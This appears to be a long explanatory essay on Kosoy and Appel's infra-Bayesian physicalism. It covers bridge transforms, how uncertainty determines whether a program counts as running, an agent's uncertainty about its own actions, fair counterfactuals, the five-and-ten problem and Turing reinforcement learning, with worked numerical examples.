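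For example, an agent that has seen a computer print millions of digits of π may assign probability 1/10 to each possible value of a digit it has not seen. If its hypothesis includes these probabilities for the $10^{100}$th digit, then under that hypothesis the program that computes the digit is running, although nobody has the resources to run it. This matters because physicalist agents care about which programs run, which could include a simulation of a happy society. An agent that assigned an exact probability to every possible output of the simulation would believe that the happy society already existed.

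The argument covers members with total mass 1, but the bridge transform also has members with less. For example, if $p$ prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, one member puts mass 1/2 on "$p$ prints 0 and is not running" and no mass anywhere else. The missing half counts as zero loss. If the loss depends only on whether $p$ is running, the adversary prefers this member to one with full mass only when the loss if $p$ is not running is more than twice the loss if it is. The possibility that $p$ might not be running can therefore still affect an agent that cares about little except whether $p$ runs. The effect shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows. With ten equally likely digits, the largest mass a member can put on leaving all ten open is 1/10.

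### How much uncertainty is enough

A range of probabilities lies between an exact probability and total uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel don't work out this case, but it follows from their definition by a short calculation. Suppose the physical world has only one state, so it carries no information. There is one program $p$, and the agent knows only that $p$ outputs 1 with probability between $l$ and $u$. Every member of the hypothesis then puts mass at most $u$ on output 1 and at most $1 - l$ on output 0.

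Take a member of the bridge transform with total mass 1. Write $n$ for its mass on "not running", $m_0$ for its mass on "running and prints 0", and $m_1$ for its mass on "running and prints 1". Changing every output to 0 moves all of $n$ to output 0 and discards $m_1$. Changing every output to 1 moves all of $n$ to output 1 and discards $m_0$. The hypothesis must allow both results, so

$$n + m_0 \le 1 - l \qquad \text{and} \qquad n + m_1 \le u.$$

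Adding these gives $2n + m_0 + m_1 \le 1 + u - l$. Since $n + m_0 + m_1 = 1$, it follows that

$$n \le u - l.$$

Setting $n = u - l$, $m_0 = 1 - u$ and $m_1 = l$ reaches this limit. The other two functions, which keep outputs the same or swap 0 and 1, add no further restrictions. The largest probability of "not running" is therefore $u - l$, the width of the range.

| Probability that $p$ prints 1 | Largest probability that $p$ is not running | Remaining mass: running, prints 0 | Remaining mass: running, prints 1 |
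|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every distribution in the range from 1/4 to 3/4 gives each of the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of at least 1/4. These shared amounts behave like exact probabilities, and $p$ is running on that half of the total probability. The distributions differ only in how they assign the other half, and $p$ can fail to run only on that half. Under total uncertainty the distributions share nothing, so the agent can treat $p$ as not running at all, which is correct for a physical world that has nothing to do with $p$.

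With more than two outputs, the range for each output has to be even narrower before the program counts as running. Suppose the agent puts the probability of each value of a digit of π between 0.09 and 0.11. If we change the output to a particular digit wherever the set $\alpha$ allows it, that digit receives all the mass on sets that contain it, so this mass can't exceed 0.11. The ten limits add up to 1.1. A set that leaves $k$ digits open is counted $k$ times when we add the ten masses, and the total mass is 1, so the sets that leave more than one digit open can have at most 0.1 of the mass in total. An agent with a fairly loose estimate of the digit's distribution must therefore believe that the physical world contains the digit with probability at least 0.9.

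Spreading ordinary weights over several hypotheses only partly helps. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that $p$ prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and 0.2 to total uncertainty about $p$, again with an uninformative physical world. The bridge transform applies to each hypothesis separately, so the largest probability that $p$ is not running is $0.8 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.2$. As evidence shifts weight to the exact hypothesis, this probability falls towards 0, although the agent has learned nothing that connects $p$ to the physical world.

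The agent can't have a sharp forecast of a program's output and also treat the program as not running. Forecasters outside the framework often do both. For example, someone might give each possible value of a digit a one-in-ten chance because nobody has calculated the digit. Within the framework, the agent must keep wide uncertainty about the output of any program whose running could matter to it.

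### When the physical world depends on the output

Kosoy and Appel do work out the case in which the agent is totally uncertain about $p$ and the physical world depends on its output. Suppose that the physical state follows the distribution $\phi_0$ if $p$ prints 0 and $\phi_1$ if it prints 1. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$d(\phi_0, \phi_1) = 1 - \sum_{x} \min(\phi_0(x), \phi_1(x)).$$

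The distance $d(\phi_0, \phi_1)$ is 0 when the distributions $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are identical and 1 when no state is possible under both. Kosoy and Appel prove that the largest probability of $p$ not running is $1 - d(\phi_0, \phi_1)$, which is the total overlap between the distributions.

The definition implies that the total mass on "not running" can't exceed the overlap of $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$. Changing every output to 0 moves the mass on "not running" at state $x$ to the pair $(0, x)$, where the hypothesis allows at most $\phi_0(x)$. Changing every output to 1 limits the same mass to $\phi_1(x)$. The mass at $x$ is therefore at most the smaller of the two, and adding these minimums over all states gives the overlap.

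In the earlier example of a screen that matches the output of $p$ with probability 0.99, the two distributions give the two digits probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, in opposite orders. Their overlap is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$, so $p$ is running with probability at least $1 - 0.02 = 0.98$. The screen behaves exactly like one that shows the true output with probability 0.98 and a coin toss otherwise, which is right with probability $0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99$. Kosoy and Appel prove that one can split any pair of distributions like this, into a part that ignores the output and a part that reveals it. They also prove that the total variation distance is the smallest possible weight for the second part, so it measures how often the physical world has to depend on the output of $p$.

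Even a faint influence gives a program a small probability of running. If $p$ printing 1 raises the chance of some event from 0.50 to 0.51, the distance is 0.01, so $p$ is running with probability at least 0.01.

All of this relies on total uncertainty about $p$. If its output had an exact probability, the program would be running whatever the distance between $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$, even 0.

### Facts the agent is certain of

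Certainty is a special case of exact probability, with an even simpler effect on the bridge transform. Suppose $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ includes a contribution with mass on a triple $(y, \alpha, x)$, and let $y'$ be any universe in $\alpha$. Sending every universe to $y'$ leaves mass on the pair $(y', x)$, so the hypothesis must allow that pair. Kosoy and Appel conclude that $\alpha$ can contain only universes that the hypothesis allows alongside the physical state $x$. If no member of the hypothesis puts mass on universes where 7 times 9 is 16, then no $\alpha$ contains such a universe. The physical world therefore contains every fact about programs that is certain under the hypothesis.

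The agent can also learn facts after it has formed its hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel show that adding a fact $F$ before or after applying the bridge transform gives the same result, as long as in the second case the agent also restricts each set $\alpha$ to the universes where $F$ holds.

The trimming can make a program count as running even though no machine has executed it. Take the three programs from the previous section, with $r$ equal to the exclusive or of $p$ and $q$, but suppose that the agent doesn't know this yet. The physical world displays the output of $p$, which is 1, and contains no information about $q$ or $r$. The set $\alpha$ then contains the four universes 100, 101, 110 and 111, where the digits are the outputs of $p$, $q$ and $r$ in that order. When the agent learns the relation, only 101 and 110 remain. Neither $q$ nor $r$ counts as running, but the physical world now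 contains the information that their outputs differ. If the physical world had also displayed $q = 0$, only 101 would remain and $r$ would count as running, because its output follows from those of $p$ and $q$.

Supposing that $p$ prints 0 is also a conjunction, after which every $\alpha$ contains only universes in which $p$ prints 0, so $p$ is always running in the supposed world. This is why the bridge transform has to compare the different outputs within a hypothesis that leaves them open, and can't just examine the result of one supposition.

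Kosoy and Appel prove a third result, about learning in general. If the agent removes members from its hypothesis, the new bridge transform is a subset of the old one. The worst case is then taken over a smaller set, so the worst-case expected loss cannot increase for any loss function. For example, if the range for $p$ narrows from "1/4 to 3/4" to "0.4 to 0.6", the probability that $p$ is not running can be at most 0.2, down from 0.5. In Kosoy and Appel's words, less uncertainty means that "more computations are instantiated".

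### Is running a matter of opinion?

If a fact becomes physically present because an agent is certain of it, whether a program is running seems to depend on what the agent knows. Two mathematicians can look at the same two displays and disagree about whether $r$ is running if only one of them knows that $r$ is the exclusive or of $p$ and $q$. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves. It matters to them because physicalism is supposed to privilege no observer, and because they would like an AI and its user to agree on which programs are running, so that both minimize the same loss.

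They reply that the agent is part of the physical world. If an agent $G$ learns a hypothesis that implies some fact $F$, the physical world then contains $G$'s knowledge, so it contains $F$. A second agent that knows $G$ to be a rational physicalist must agree that $F$ is physically present if $G$ learns the hypothesis, whether or not it has worked out $F$ for itself. From this they conclude only that these facts may be objective in some sense. They suggest looking for theorems about when physicalist agents must agree, but they don't offer one.

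The reply is convincing for facts that $G$ has worked out, but less so for exact probabilities. If $G$ has calculated that 7 times 9 is 63, its memory holds the answer, and anyone could in principle find it there. But if $G$ gives each value of a distant digit of π a probability of exactly 1/10, its memory holds ten equal numbers, and nobody could recover the digit from them. Yet under $G$'s hypothesis, the physical world contains the digit. A second agent that knew everything about $G$ but was totally uncertain about the digit would find nothing in $G$ that depends on the digit, and would have no reason to agree.

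A defender could answer that $G$ is wrong to adopt an exact probability for something that nothing in its world computes, and that a well-designed prior would favour hypotheses with wider uncertainty. That would protect objectivity, but it would also stop the agent from using what it has learned about the frequency of digits in the most natural way. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case.

### The 2025 version

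The monotonicity principle was the least popular part of the original theory. It implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome and that adding a separate world never makes things worse. People can easily imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing, and Kosoy has called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, removes the principle using mathematics that Kosoy devised.

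The new version defines a hypothesis directly as a set of contributions on pairs $(y, \alpha)$, without a physical state. The conditions are similar to those for the bridge transform. The true universe $y$ must be in $\alpha$, and if the set contains a contribution, it must also contain every contribution obtained by changing $y$ within $\alpha$. If the hypothesis allows universe 1 to be true while the physical world leaves universes 1, 2 and 3 open, it must also allow 2 or 3 to be true in the same circumstances. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example that a hypothesis can't fix the value of 7 times 9 at 63 unless something, somewhere, computes it.

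To get such a hypothesis from beliefs about physics, the article defines a *conservative bridge transform* and renames the original the *liberal* one. The conservative version starts from the members of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ in which as few programs as possible are running, meaning that no mass could move to a larger $\alpha$ without breaking the rules. It then adds the results of tampering, along with averages, limits and smaller contributions. Kosoy interprets this as assuming that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

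An agent can now be certain that a program is not running, so it can also prefer that outcome. For example, it might want to avoid running a detailed simulation of someone suffering, even as part of its own thinking. The article argues that the agent can still reason about such a simulation by using rough rules to conclude that the experience would be unpleasant, while leaving the precise details open. The physical world then contains one general fact about the program but not the full computation.

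Exact probabilities are still a problem in the new version. Suppose a hypothesis gives $p$ an exact probability of printing 1, and a full-mass member leaves both outputs open with some positive mass. If $p$ prints 0 in part of that mass, tampering can change the 0 to a 1, and the result must also be a member of the hypothesis. But this new member gives output 1 more than its exact probability, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies with the outputs swapped if $p$ prints 1. So an agent that wants to avoid running a simulation must leave the details of the simulation's output open and also avoid giving them exact probabilities.

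For the program with a range of probabilities from $l$ to $u$ and an uninformative physical world, full-mass members of the liberal transform give "not running" a probability of at most $u - l$, while those of the conservative transform give it exactly $u - l$. Any full-mass member of the liberal transform with less than $u - l$ on "not running" still has mass that could move to the larger set $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$, so the conservative transform drops it. With the range from 1/4 to 3/4, $p$ is running with probability exactly 1/2. The agent's ignorance about an output now fixes the probability that the program is running, whereas under the liberal transform it set only a lower limit.

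The article also shows that if a hypothesis implies that $q$ runs exactly when $p$ prints 0, then $p$ must be running too, because whether $q$ runs depends on $p$'s output. If $p$ has more than two possible outputs, it may be running only in part, because the physical world has to determine only whether the output is 0.

The drawback of the change is that learning can now add possibilities as well as remove them. The article gives an example with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. Under total uncertainty, the conservative transform implies that both universes are open and that programs and physics are unconnected. If the agent then becomes certain that universe 1 is true, $\alpha$ must be $\{1\}$, which the conservative transform had ruled out but the liberal transform had allowed from the start. Under the conservative transform, an agent whose loss is 1 if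 the program distinguishing the two universes is running, and 0 if it isn't, would have an expected loss of 0 before learning that universe 1 is true and 1 afterwards. The original theory guarantees that this can't happen.

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning, even in the version of the framework without it. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that a program is not running, and she expects this to limit the guarantees that anyone can prove about physicalist agents.

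## The agent's uncertainty about its own decision

The set $R$ of programs has to include the agent itself. Kosoy and Appel write $G$ for the agent's source code, which takes a history (the actions and observations so far) and returns the next action. Running $G$ on any history $h$ is a program like any other, so every computational universe $y$ assigns it an output, written $G_y(h)$. The agent is therefore uncertain about what it will do after $h$ in the same way that it is uncertain about the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Both are outputs of programs that the agent has not run to the end.

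To make a decision, the agent has to compare counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if $G$ returned one action or another. This adds a difficulty. $G$ has only one output on each history, so all but one of the agent's suppositions contradict a mathematical fact.

### Supposing a policy

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every history. To evaluate $\pi$, the agent starts with the combined result of its bridge transforms, a set $B$ of contributions on pairs $(y, \alpha)$. It takes the conjunction of $B$ with the set $C^\pi$ of pairs in which $G$ acts as $\pi$ prescribes, and then computes the worst-case expected loss of what remains:

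$$\text{score}(\pi) = (B \cap \top_{C^\pi})(L).$$

The agent follows the policy with the lowest score. (It could find that policy by brute-force search, at an enormous cost in computing time.)

Since $G$'s output on $h$ is a single mathematical fact, supposing a different output changes what happens everywhere that $G$ runs on $h$. *Embedded Agency* asks whether a robot with an identical twin should act as if its decision controlled both. In the physicalist framework, it should. Suppose two prisoners run the same code on the same history. Each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. The loss would be 1 if $G$ stayed silent and 2 if it confessed, so the agent stays silent. If the other prisoner instead runs an unrelated program about which the agent is totally uncertain, the worst-case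 loss is 3 for silence and 2 for confession, so the agent confesses.

The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy told Filan that the number isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how to count a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

### What goes wrong with exact probabilities

Suppose the agent has one decision to make, between actions $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ has a loss of 0.2 and action $b$ has a loss of 1, so it should choose $a$. Suppose also that the agent has thought about its own character and gives $a$ a probability of exactly 0.9 and $b$ a probability of exactly 0.1. Since conjunction leaves the masses unscaled, the scores are

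$$0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.18 \quad \text{for } a, \qquad 0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.1 \quad \text{for } b.$$

The agent chooses $b$, the worse action, because it thought $b$ unlikely and the missing 0.9 of probability counts as zero loss. If the agent is totally uncertain about its own action, each supposition keeps a full probability distribution. The scores are then 0.2 and 1, and the agent chooses $a$.

| Belief about the agent's own action | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Choice |
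|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly $a$ | 0.2 | 0 | $b$ |
| $a$ with probability exactly 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 | $b$ |
| $a$ with probability 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.15 | $b$ |
| $a$ with probability exactly 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $a$ |
| $a$ with probability 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | $a$ |
| Total uncertainty | 0.2 | 1 | $a$ |

Of the probabilities that the belief allows for an action, only the highest affects the action's score. A probability of exactly 0.5 for each action gives the right choice because it shrinks both losses equally, but the agent can't rely on the probabilities being equal. With these losses, it switches to $b$ as soon as it considers $a$ more than five times as likely as $b$. If the losses were closer together, a smaller ratio would be enough to make it switch.

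Kosoy told a reader about this problem with exact probabilities for the agent's own actions, saying that selecting most policies "would produce 'Nirvana'". In infra-Bayesianism, Nirvana is an imaginary outcome with the best possible reward, which the agent receives if it acts against the policy that a hypothesis assumes it follows. Nirvana is useful when the agent's belief is a large set of distributions, because an adversary who wants the agent to lose will choose one that doesn't lead to Nirvana. If the belief is a single distribution, the adversary has no other distribution to choose. In the physicalist framework, missing mass has the same effect as Nirvana.

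An agent that makes ten yes-or-no decisions has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at most ten can have a probability of 0.1 or higher. If no loss exceeds 1, most of the policies (at least 1,014) score below 0.1, however disastrous they are.

Ordinary conditioning would correct the scores in this example by dividing each one by the probability of its action, which gives 0.2 and 1 again. But *Embedded Agency* notes that conditioning fails if the agent is certain what it will do, because it then has to divide by zero to score any other action. With sets of distributions, rescaling can also make an agent abandon its own plans, as in the coin example.

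Even when the division is possible, conditioning can lead to bad decisions. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and many other things would go badly. The agent expects a terrible outcome conditional on going right, so it goes left even if the right path is better. A physicalist agent instead supposes that the program $G$ has a different output, and a cosmic ray cannot change a program's mathematical output. Supposing that $G$ returns "right" therefore gives the agent no reason to expect damaged circuits, unless a hypothesis links the two.

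### Naive and fair counterfactuals

The simplest choice of $C^\pi$ requires $G$ to agree with $\pi$ on every history. Kosoy and Appel call this version naive and reject it because it makes the agent responsible for what its code does in response to fake memories. Somebody could run $G$ on a history that never took place, and the agent would have to account for that run when choosing its policy.

Suppose the agent gives weight 0.6 to World 1 and 0.4 to World 2. It runs a test on day 1, which shows green in World 1 and red in World 2. On day 2, it could do several things but decides to wait. On day 3, it has to say which world it is in, and a wrong answer costs 0.5. In World 1, however, a prankster also runs $G$ on the complete memory "I tested, saw red and waited", without ever having run it on the shorter memory "I tested and saw red". If this run answers "World 2", the loss increases by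 another 0.5. (In the full theory, losses would attach to programs that run in the two worlds. Here they attach directly to what happens.)

| Answer after green | Answer after red | Score, naive | Score, fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | World 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| World 1 | World 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| World 2 | World 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| World 2 | World 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Under the naive version, the agent always answers "World 1" and ignores its own test. More testing wouldn't help if the prankster could fake those results too. Kosoy and Appel object that learning requires an agent to trust its memory, so no theorem could guarantee that a naive agent learns anything.

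Their *fair* version of $C^\pi$ requires $G$ to agree with $\pi$ only on histories that meet two conditions:

1. The physical world contains the fact that $G$ chose each action recorded in the history. Formally, all the computational universes in $\alpha$ agree on those choices.
2. The history is consistent with $y$, which means that if it records the computer reporting a program's output, $y$ assigns that output to the program.

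In World 1, nothing ever runs $G$ on "I tested and saw red". The universes in $\alpha$ therefore differ on what $G$ would do next, and the memory of having waited fails the first condition. The adversary, rather than the policy, now determines the answer in the prankster's run. It always chooses "World 2", which adds $0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.3$ to the loss of every policy that would have answered "World 1" after red. The agent's best policy is now to believe its test.

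If the weights are right and the prankster is real, the policy that ignores the test loses 0.2 on average, while the policy that follows it loses 0.3. The fair agent loses the extra 0.1 because it treats part of what its code does as outside its control.

Fairness also doesn't exclude every fake history, because its first condition checks remembered actions but not remembered observations. If the prankster also ran $G$ on "I tested and saw red", that history would count, because the agent really did choose to test. The universe would then be running $G$ on both the green and the red result. Kosoy described a similar case to Filan, in which a hypothesis predicts that the agent will enter both a green room and a red one. She counts these as two copies of the agent seeing different things.

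Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative, since they had only one result to support it. Whether a pair $(y, \alpha)$ counts as consistent with $\pi$ depends only on what $\pi$ does on histories that can arise under it, so what $\pi$ would do after an action it never takes has no effect. They also check that the framework agrees with ordinary infra-Bayesianism when there is a fixed boundary between agent and environment. If the agent cares only about its own experiences and nothing simulates it on histories that don't occur, each policy's score equals its ordinary worst-case expected loss. This equality fails when the environment contains such simulations, because the agent's losses then include what its simulated copies experience.

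The theory lacks a theorem about learning. Kosoy told Filan that the original article proves no bounds on an agent's losses, but that she expected simple ones to be possible. For example, if an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without incurring any loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

### How an agent gets its own source code

To find $G$ among the programs in $R$, the agent needs to know its own source code. This sounds as if the program would have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers avoid the regress with a *quine*, which Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, define as a deterministic program that prints itself. An English version is:

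> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes down the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. The text quotes only its first half, and following the instruction rebuilds the rest. A program can use the same trick to store its complete source code in memory, and it can then look for that code in any hypothesis.

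Even if a physicalist agent knows its own source code $G$, it doesn't know what $G$ will return, at least until it finishes deciding. Similarly, someone can know a program that computes the $10^{100}$th digit of π without knowing the digit.

Some agents, including humans, don't know their source code. Kosoy doesn't consider this a serious problem. If the theory is advice, it tells a person to follow a certain procedure, and the procedure can use a quine to find its own code. If the theory is used to measure an agent's intelligence, only the measuring procedure needs the code. She has also pointed out that a quine isn't unique. Different programs can follow the theory's advice, each reasoning about its own code, and they may reach different decisions. She thinks this might help with some puzzles in which an agent that reasons about its own code does worse than one that considers only what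 its action causes.

### The five-and-ten problem

Theories that use proofs instead of probabilities also have difficulty with false suppositions. In the standard example in *Embedded Agency*, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants as much money as possible, and it knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to one amount, taking the \$10 leads to another, and the first amount is larger. If it finds one, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

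With enough time to search, the agent takes the \$5. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.
2. The first half of $S$ is then true, because the universe pays \$5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
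3. So if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true, and the agent can prove this by repeating the first two steps.
4. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true", then one can prove $S$. So $S$ has a proof, and the agent finds it.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thinking does not correct the mistake, because the agent's choice makes $S$ true. Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can reason the same way about the case where it does. In the Troll Bridge problem, a similar proof misleads agents that use probabilities.

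A physicalist agent doesn't use the rule that a false statement implies everything. A computational universe in which $G$ takes the \$10 is an element of $\Gamma$ whether or not it is the true one, and the hypothesis assigns it a distribution over physical states like any other. Suppose the loss is 0.75 for getting \$5 and 0.5 for getting \$10, and the agent is totally uncertain about $G$. If the physical world pays whatever $G$ takes, taking the \$5 scores 0.75 and taking the \$10 scores 0.5, so the agent takes the \$10. It could mistakenly take the \$5 only if taking the \$10 paid badly under its hypothesis, which would be an ordinary error about the physical world.

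This protection depends on the agent's uncertainty about its own action. If the agent is certain that it takes the \$5, the \$10 has a score of 0, so the agent takes the \$10. If it is certain that it takes the \$10, it takes the \$5 for the same reason. A physicalist agent that is certain of its own action therefore makes its belief false, whereas an agent that trusts a spurious proof makes the proof's conclusion true.

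### When the agent works out what it will do

Near the end of its deliberation, an agent may be able to tell what it is about to do. If it became certain of that action, the alternatives would look perfect to it. Kosoy told the reader that an agent "must have Knightian uncertainty" about its future behaviour for its counterfactuals to mean anything. But neither she nor Appel proves that a reasonable agent will always meet this requirement.

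The agent is protected partly because it evaluates whole policies against a prior that it never revises, so what it discovers while deliberating doesn't enter its beliefs. It can calculate that $a$ has the lowest score, and therefore that $G$ will return $a$, but the total uncertainty about $G$ in its prior doesn't change.

The prior could be the problem, because it might include a hypothesis that fixes the agent's action. Suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to a hypothesis in which $G$ certainly returns $a$, and weight $1 - w$ to total uncertainty. If the loss is 0.2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, then $a$ scores 0.2 and $b$ scores $1 - w$, so the agent switches to $b$ once $w$ exceeds 0.8. If the loss for $b$ is 0.3 instead, the agent switches once $w$ exceeds 1/3. In both cases, choosing $b$ makes the hypothesis false, so a hypothesis that fixes the agent's action cannot both be true and have enough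 weight to make the agent take a different action.

One reason not to expect such hypotheses is that an agent can't fully describe a world that contains it, which is also the general motivation for infra-Bayesianism. This is a good reason not to expect hypotheses that predict the agent by simulating it. To evaluate one, $G$ would have to run a complete copy of $G$, which would have to do the same.

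The argument is less convincing for a hypothesis that specifies, without any calculation, that $G$ returns $a$ on history $h$. Such a hypothesis takes little computation to evaluate, and Kosoy and Appel's definitions don't exclude it. Hypotheses of this kind may do little harm if the prior treats the actions alike, since equal weights on "certainly $a$" and "certainly $b$" shrink both scores in the same proportion. The danger arises when the prior favours one action and $G$ does return that action.

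The agent could also use its computer to run $G$. Kosoy and Appel's result on agents with a computer assumes that the other programs it can run are not entangled with the agent's choices. They explain that an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience those simulations, whereas an agent with a fixed boundary between itself and the world would not expect to.

Suppose an agent plans to do the opposite of whatever the computer reports about its next action. A wrong report makes the history inconsistent with $y$, so the fair version ignores that history. A correct report is impossible because the agent would contradict it. Assuming this policy therefore means assuming that a working computer never delivers the report, and any hypothesis about the computer has to specify what happens instead.

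## Learning about computations by running programs

An agent with a computer can find out what many programs output by running them. Kosoy built a learning theory on this in 2019, two years before she and Appel published the physicalist framework. She was replying to Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and wanted to explain how an agent can learn a great deal about a situation before it meets it. Demski argued that once a chess player understands the rules, her progress should depend mostly on thinking time and much less on how many games she has played. Kosoy agreed that thinking time sometimes limits progress, but pointed out that the player has to learn the rules from somewhere first.

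Kosoy proposed *Turing reinforcement learning*, which connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. A reinforcement learner is an agent that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards or avoid losses. The agent can run a program on the computer for a limited time and observe the result. Under the agent's prior, the computer's answers are consistent, so a program that printed 1 yesterday will print 1 today.

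The agent's hypotheses can also describe part of the environment by naming a program. For example, a hypothesis might be that the water level in a harbour on day $t$ is the number that program $P$ prints for input $t$. The hypothesis doesn't have to include these numbers or specify anything else about the harbour. If the agent believes this hypothesis, it can forecast the water level on day $t$ by running $P$ on input $t$.

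Kosoy thought the prior could also include some knowledge of what programs mean. She doubted that this could extend to proving theorems about programs if the agent was to be even roughly feasible. She and Demski disagreed about whether the theory needed formal logic at all.

### Running a program or guessing its output

Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and the agent is asked which. A wrong guess gives a loss of 1, a right guess gives a loss of 0, and abstaining gives a loss of 0.6. The agent can also run the program first, for a loss of 0.1, and then give the right answer.

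| Action | Expected loss at even odds | Worst-case expected loss under total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guess 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss a private coin and guess what it shows | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Abstain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Run the program, then answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Running the program is the best choice under both kinds of uncertainty. Without the computer or a coin, an agent with even odds will guess, and a totally uncertain agent will abstain.

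The coin lowers the worst-case loss because the adversary can't choose the program's output based on a guess that the agent hasn't made yet. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent guesses 1. Its expected loss is $q$ if the program prints 0 and $1-q$ if the program prints 1. The larger of these losses is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where both are 0.5. With a private coin, the totally uncertain agent therefore guesses instead of abstaining.

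"Private" means that the hypothesis gives the coin the same probabilities whatever the program prints. A hypothesis of total uncertainty over all pairs of output and coin toss fails this condition, because it includes a distribution in which the coin is always wrong. The same problem arises if the agent uses a pseudorandom generator as its coin. The generator is also a program, and if the agent leaves open how the two programs' outputs are correlated, the worst case is 1 again.

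In this example, the totally uncertain agent would pay up to 0.5 to run the program if it could otherwise flip a coin to choose its bet. An agent that assigns even odds to the outputs would pay the same. The amounts differ if the agent knows something about the output. In the earlier betting example, where the program prints 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, a coin doesn't help. An agent that judges by the worst case would pay up to 0.45 for a run, while an agent that settled on the midpoint would pay only 0.375.

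All of this depends on the agent trusting the computer. If the agent's hypothesis allowed reports unrelated to the program's output, the adversary could choose misleading ones. The agent would lose 0.1 on a report it couldn't use and then toss its coin, for a total expected loss of 0.6.

A time limit on the run has a similar effect. Suppose the program finishes in time with probability $t$, and the agent tosses its coin if it doesn't. The expected loss is $0.1 + 0.5(1-t)$, which is lower than 0.5 only if $t$ is greater than 0.2. An agent that is totally uncertain about whether the program will finish should therefore toss the coin without running the program.

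### Choosing which programs to run

Kosoy claimed that Turing reinforcement learning manages computing resources better than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the designer allocates them in advance by choosing which hypotheses go on the learner's list. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a learner can usually come close to the best policy for its prior only if it can feasibly compute a good policy for each hypothesis, which usually requires enough computing power to simulate each one. A hypothesis that involves a slow program therefore has to be left off the list, even if it is true.

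In Turing reinforcement learning, the agent can consider a hypothesis that refers to a slow program without running it. The agent decides which programs are worth running, and when.

Suppose the agent faces 100 yes-or-no questions, each about the output of a different program, and each run adds 0.1 to its loss. A wrong answer adds 1 on ten of the questions and 0.05 on the other ninety. An agent that has to run every program loses $100 \cdot 0.1 = 10$. An agent that can't run any of them and tosses a private coin for each answer expects to lose $10 \cdot 0.5 + 90 \cdot 0.025 = 7.25$. An agent that runs the programs for the ten important questions and tosses the coin for the rest expects to lose $10 \cdot 0.1 + 90 \cdot 0.025 = 3.25$.

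This calculation leaves out the computation needed to work out which questions are important. For an agent with limited computing power, that can be as much of a problem as running the programs.

### Reasoning before observing

Kosoy used her proposal to show how an agent could prepare for a situation by thinking about it, as Demski wanted. Her example has two programs, $P_1$ and $P_2$, that give the same output for every input. $P_1$ is short but slow, and $P_2$ is long but fast. The environment depends on $P_1$, so two hypotheses about it are true. $H_1$ describes the environment using $P_1$, and $H_2$ describes it using $P_2$.

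For example, suppose the agent receives one question a day and has one second to reply. The right answer is the output of $P_1$ on that day's input. $P_1$ takes a minute to run and 50 bits to describe, while $P_2$ takes a millisecond to run and 5,000 bits to describe. The losses are the same as before, with a loss of 0.1 for running $P_2$.

$H_1$ is simple, so the agent can learn it quickly. In an easy learning problem, where each observation rules out half of the wrong hypotheses, learning a hypothesis takes roughly as many observations as it has bits. The agent would learn $H_1$ in about 50 days. But $P_1$ finishes long after the deadline, so even then the agent can do no better than toss its coin and lose 0.5 a day.

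The agent would lose only 0.1 a day with $H_2$, but it would need about 5,000 days (more than 13 years) to learn $H_2$ from the environment. Complexity can cause much larger losses than this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a game in which the agent has to enter a password one binary digit at a time and receives no reward until it gets the whole password right. Each extra digit adds about one bit to the description of the game and doubles the number of possible passwords, so there are more than a million passwords with 20 digits.

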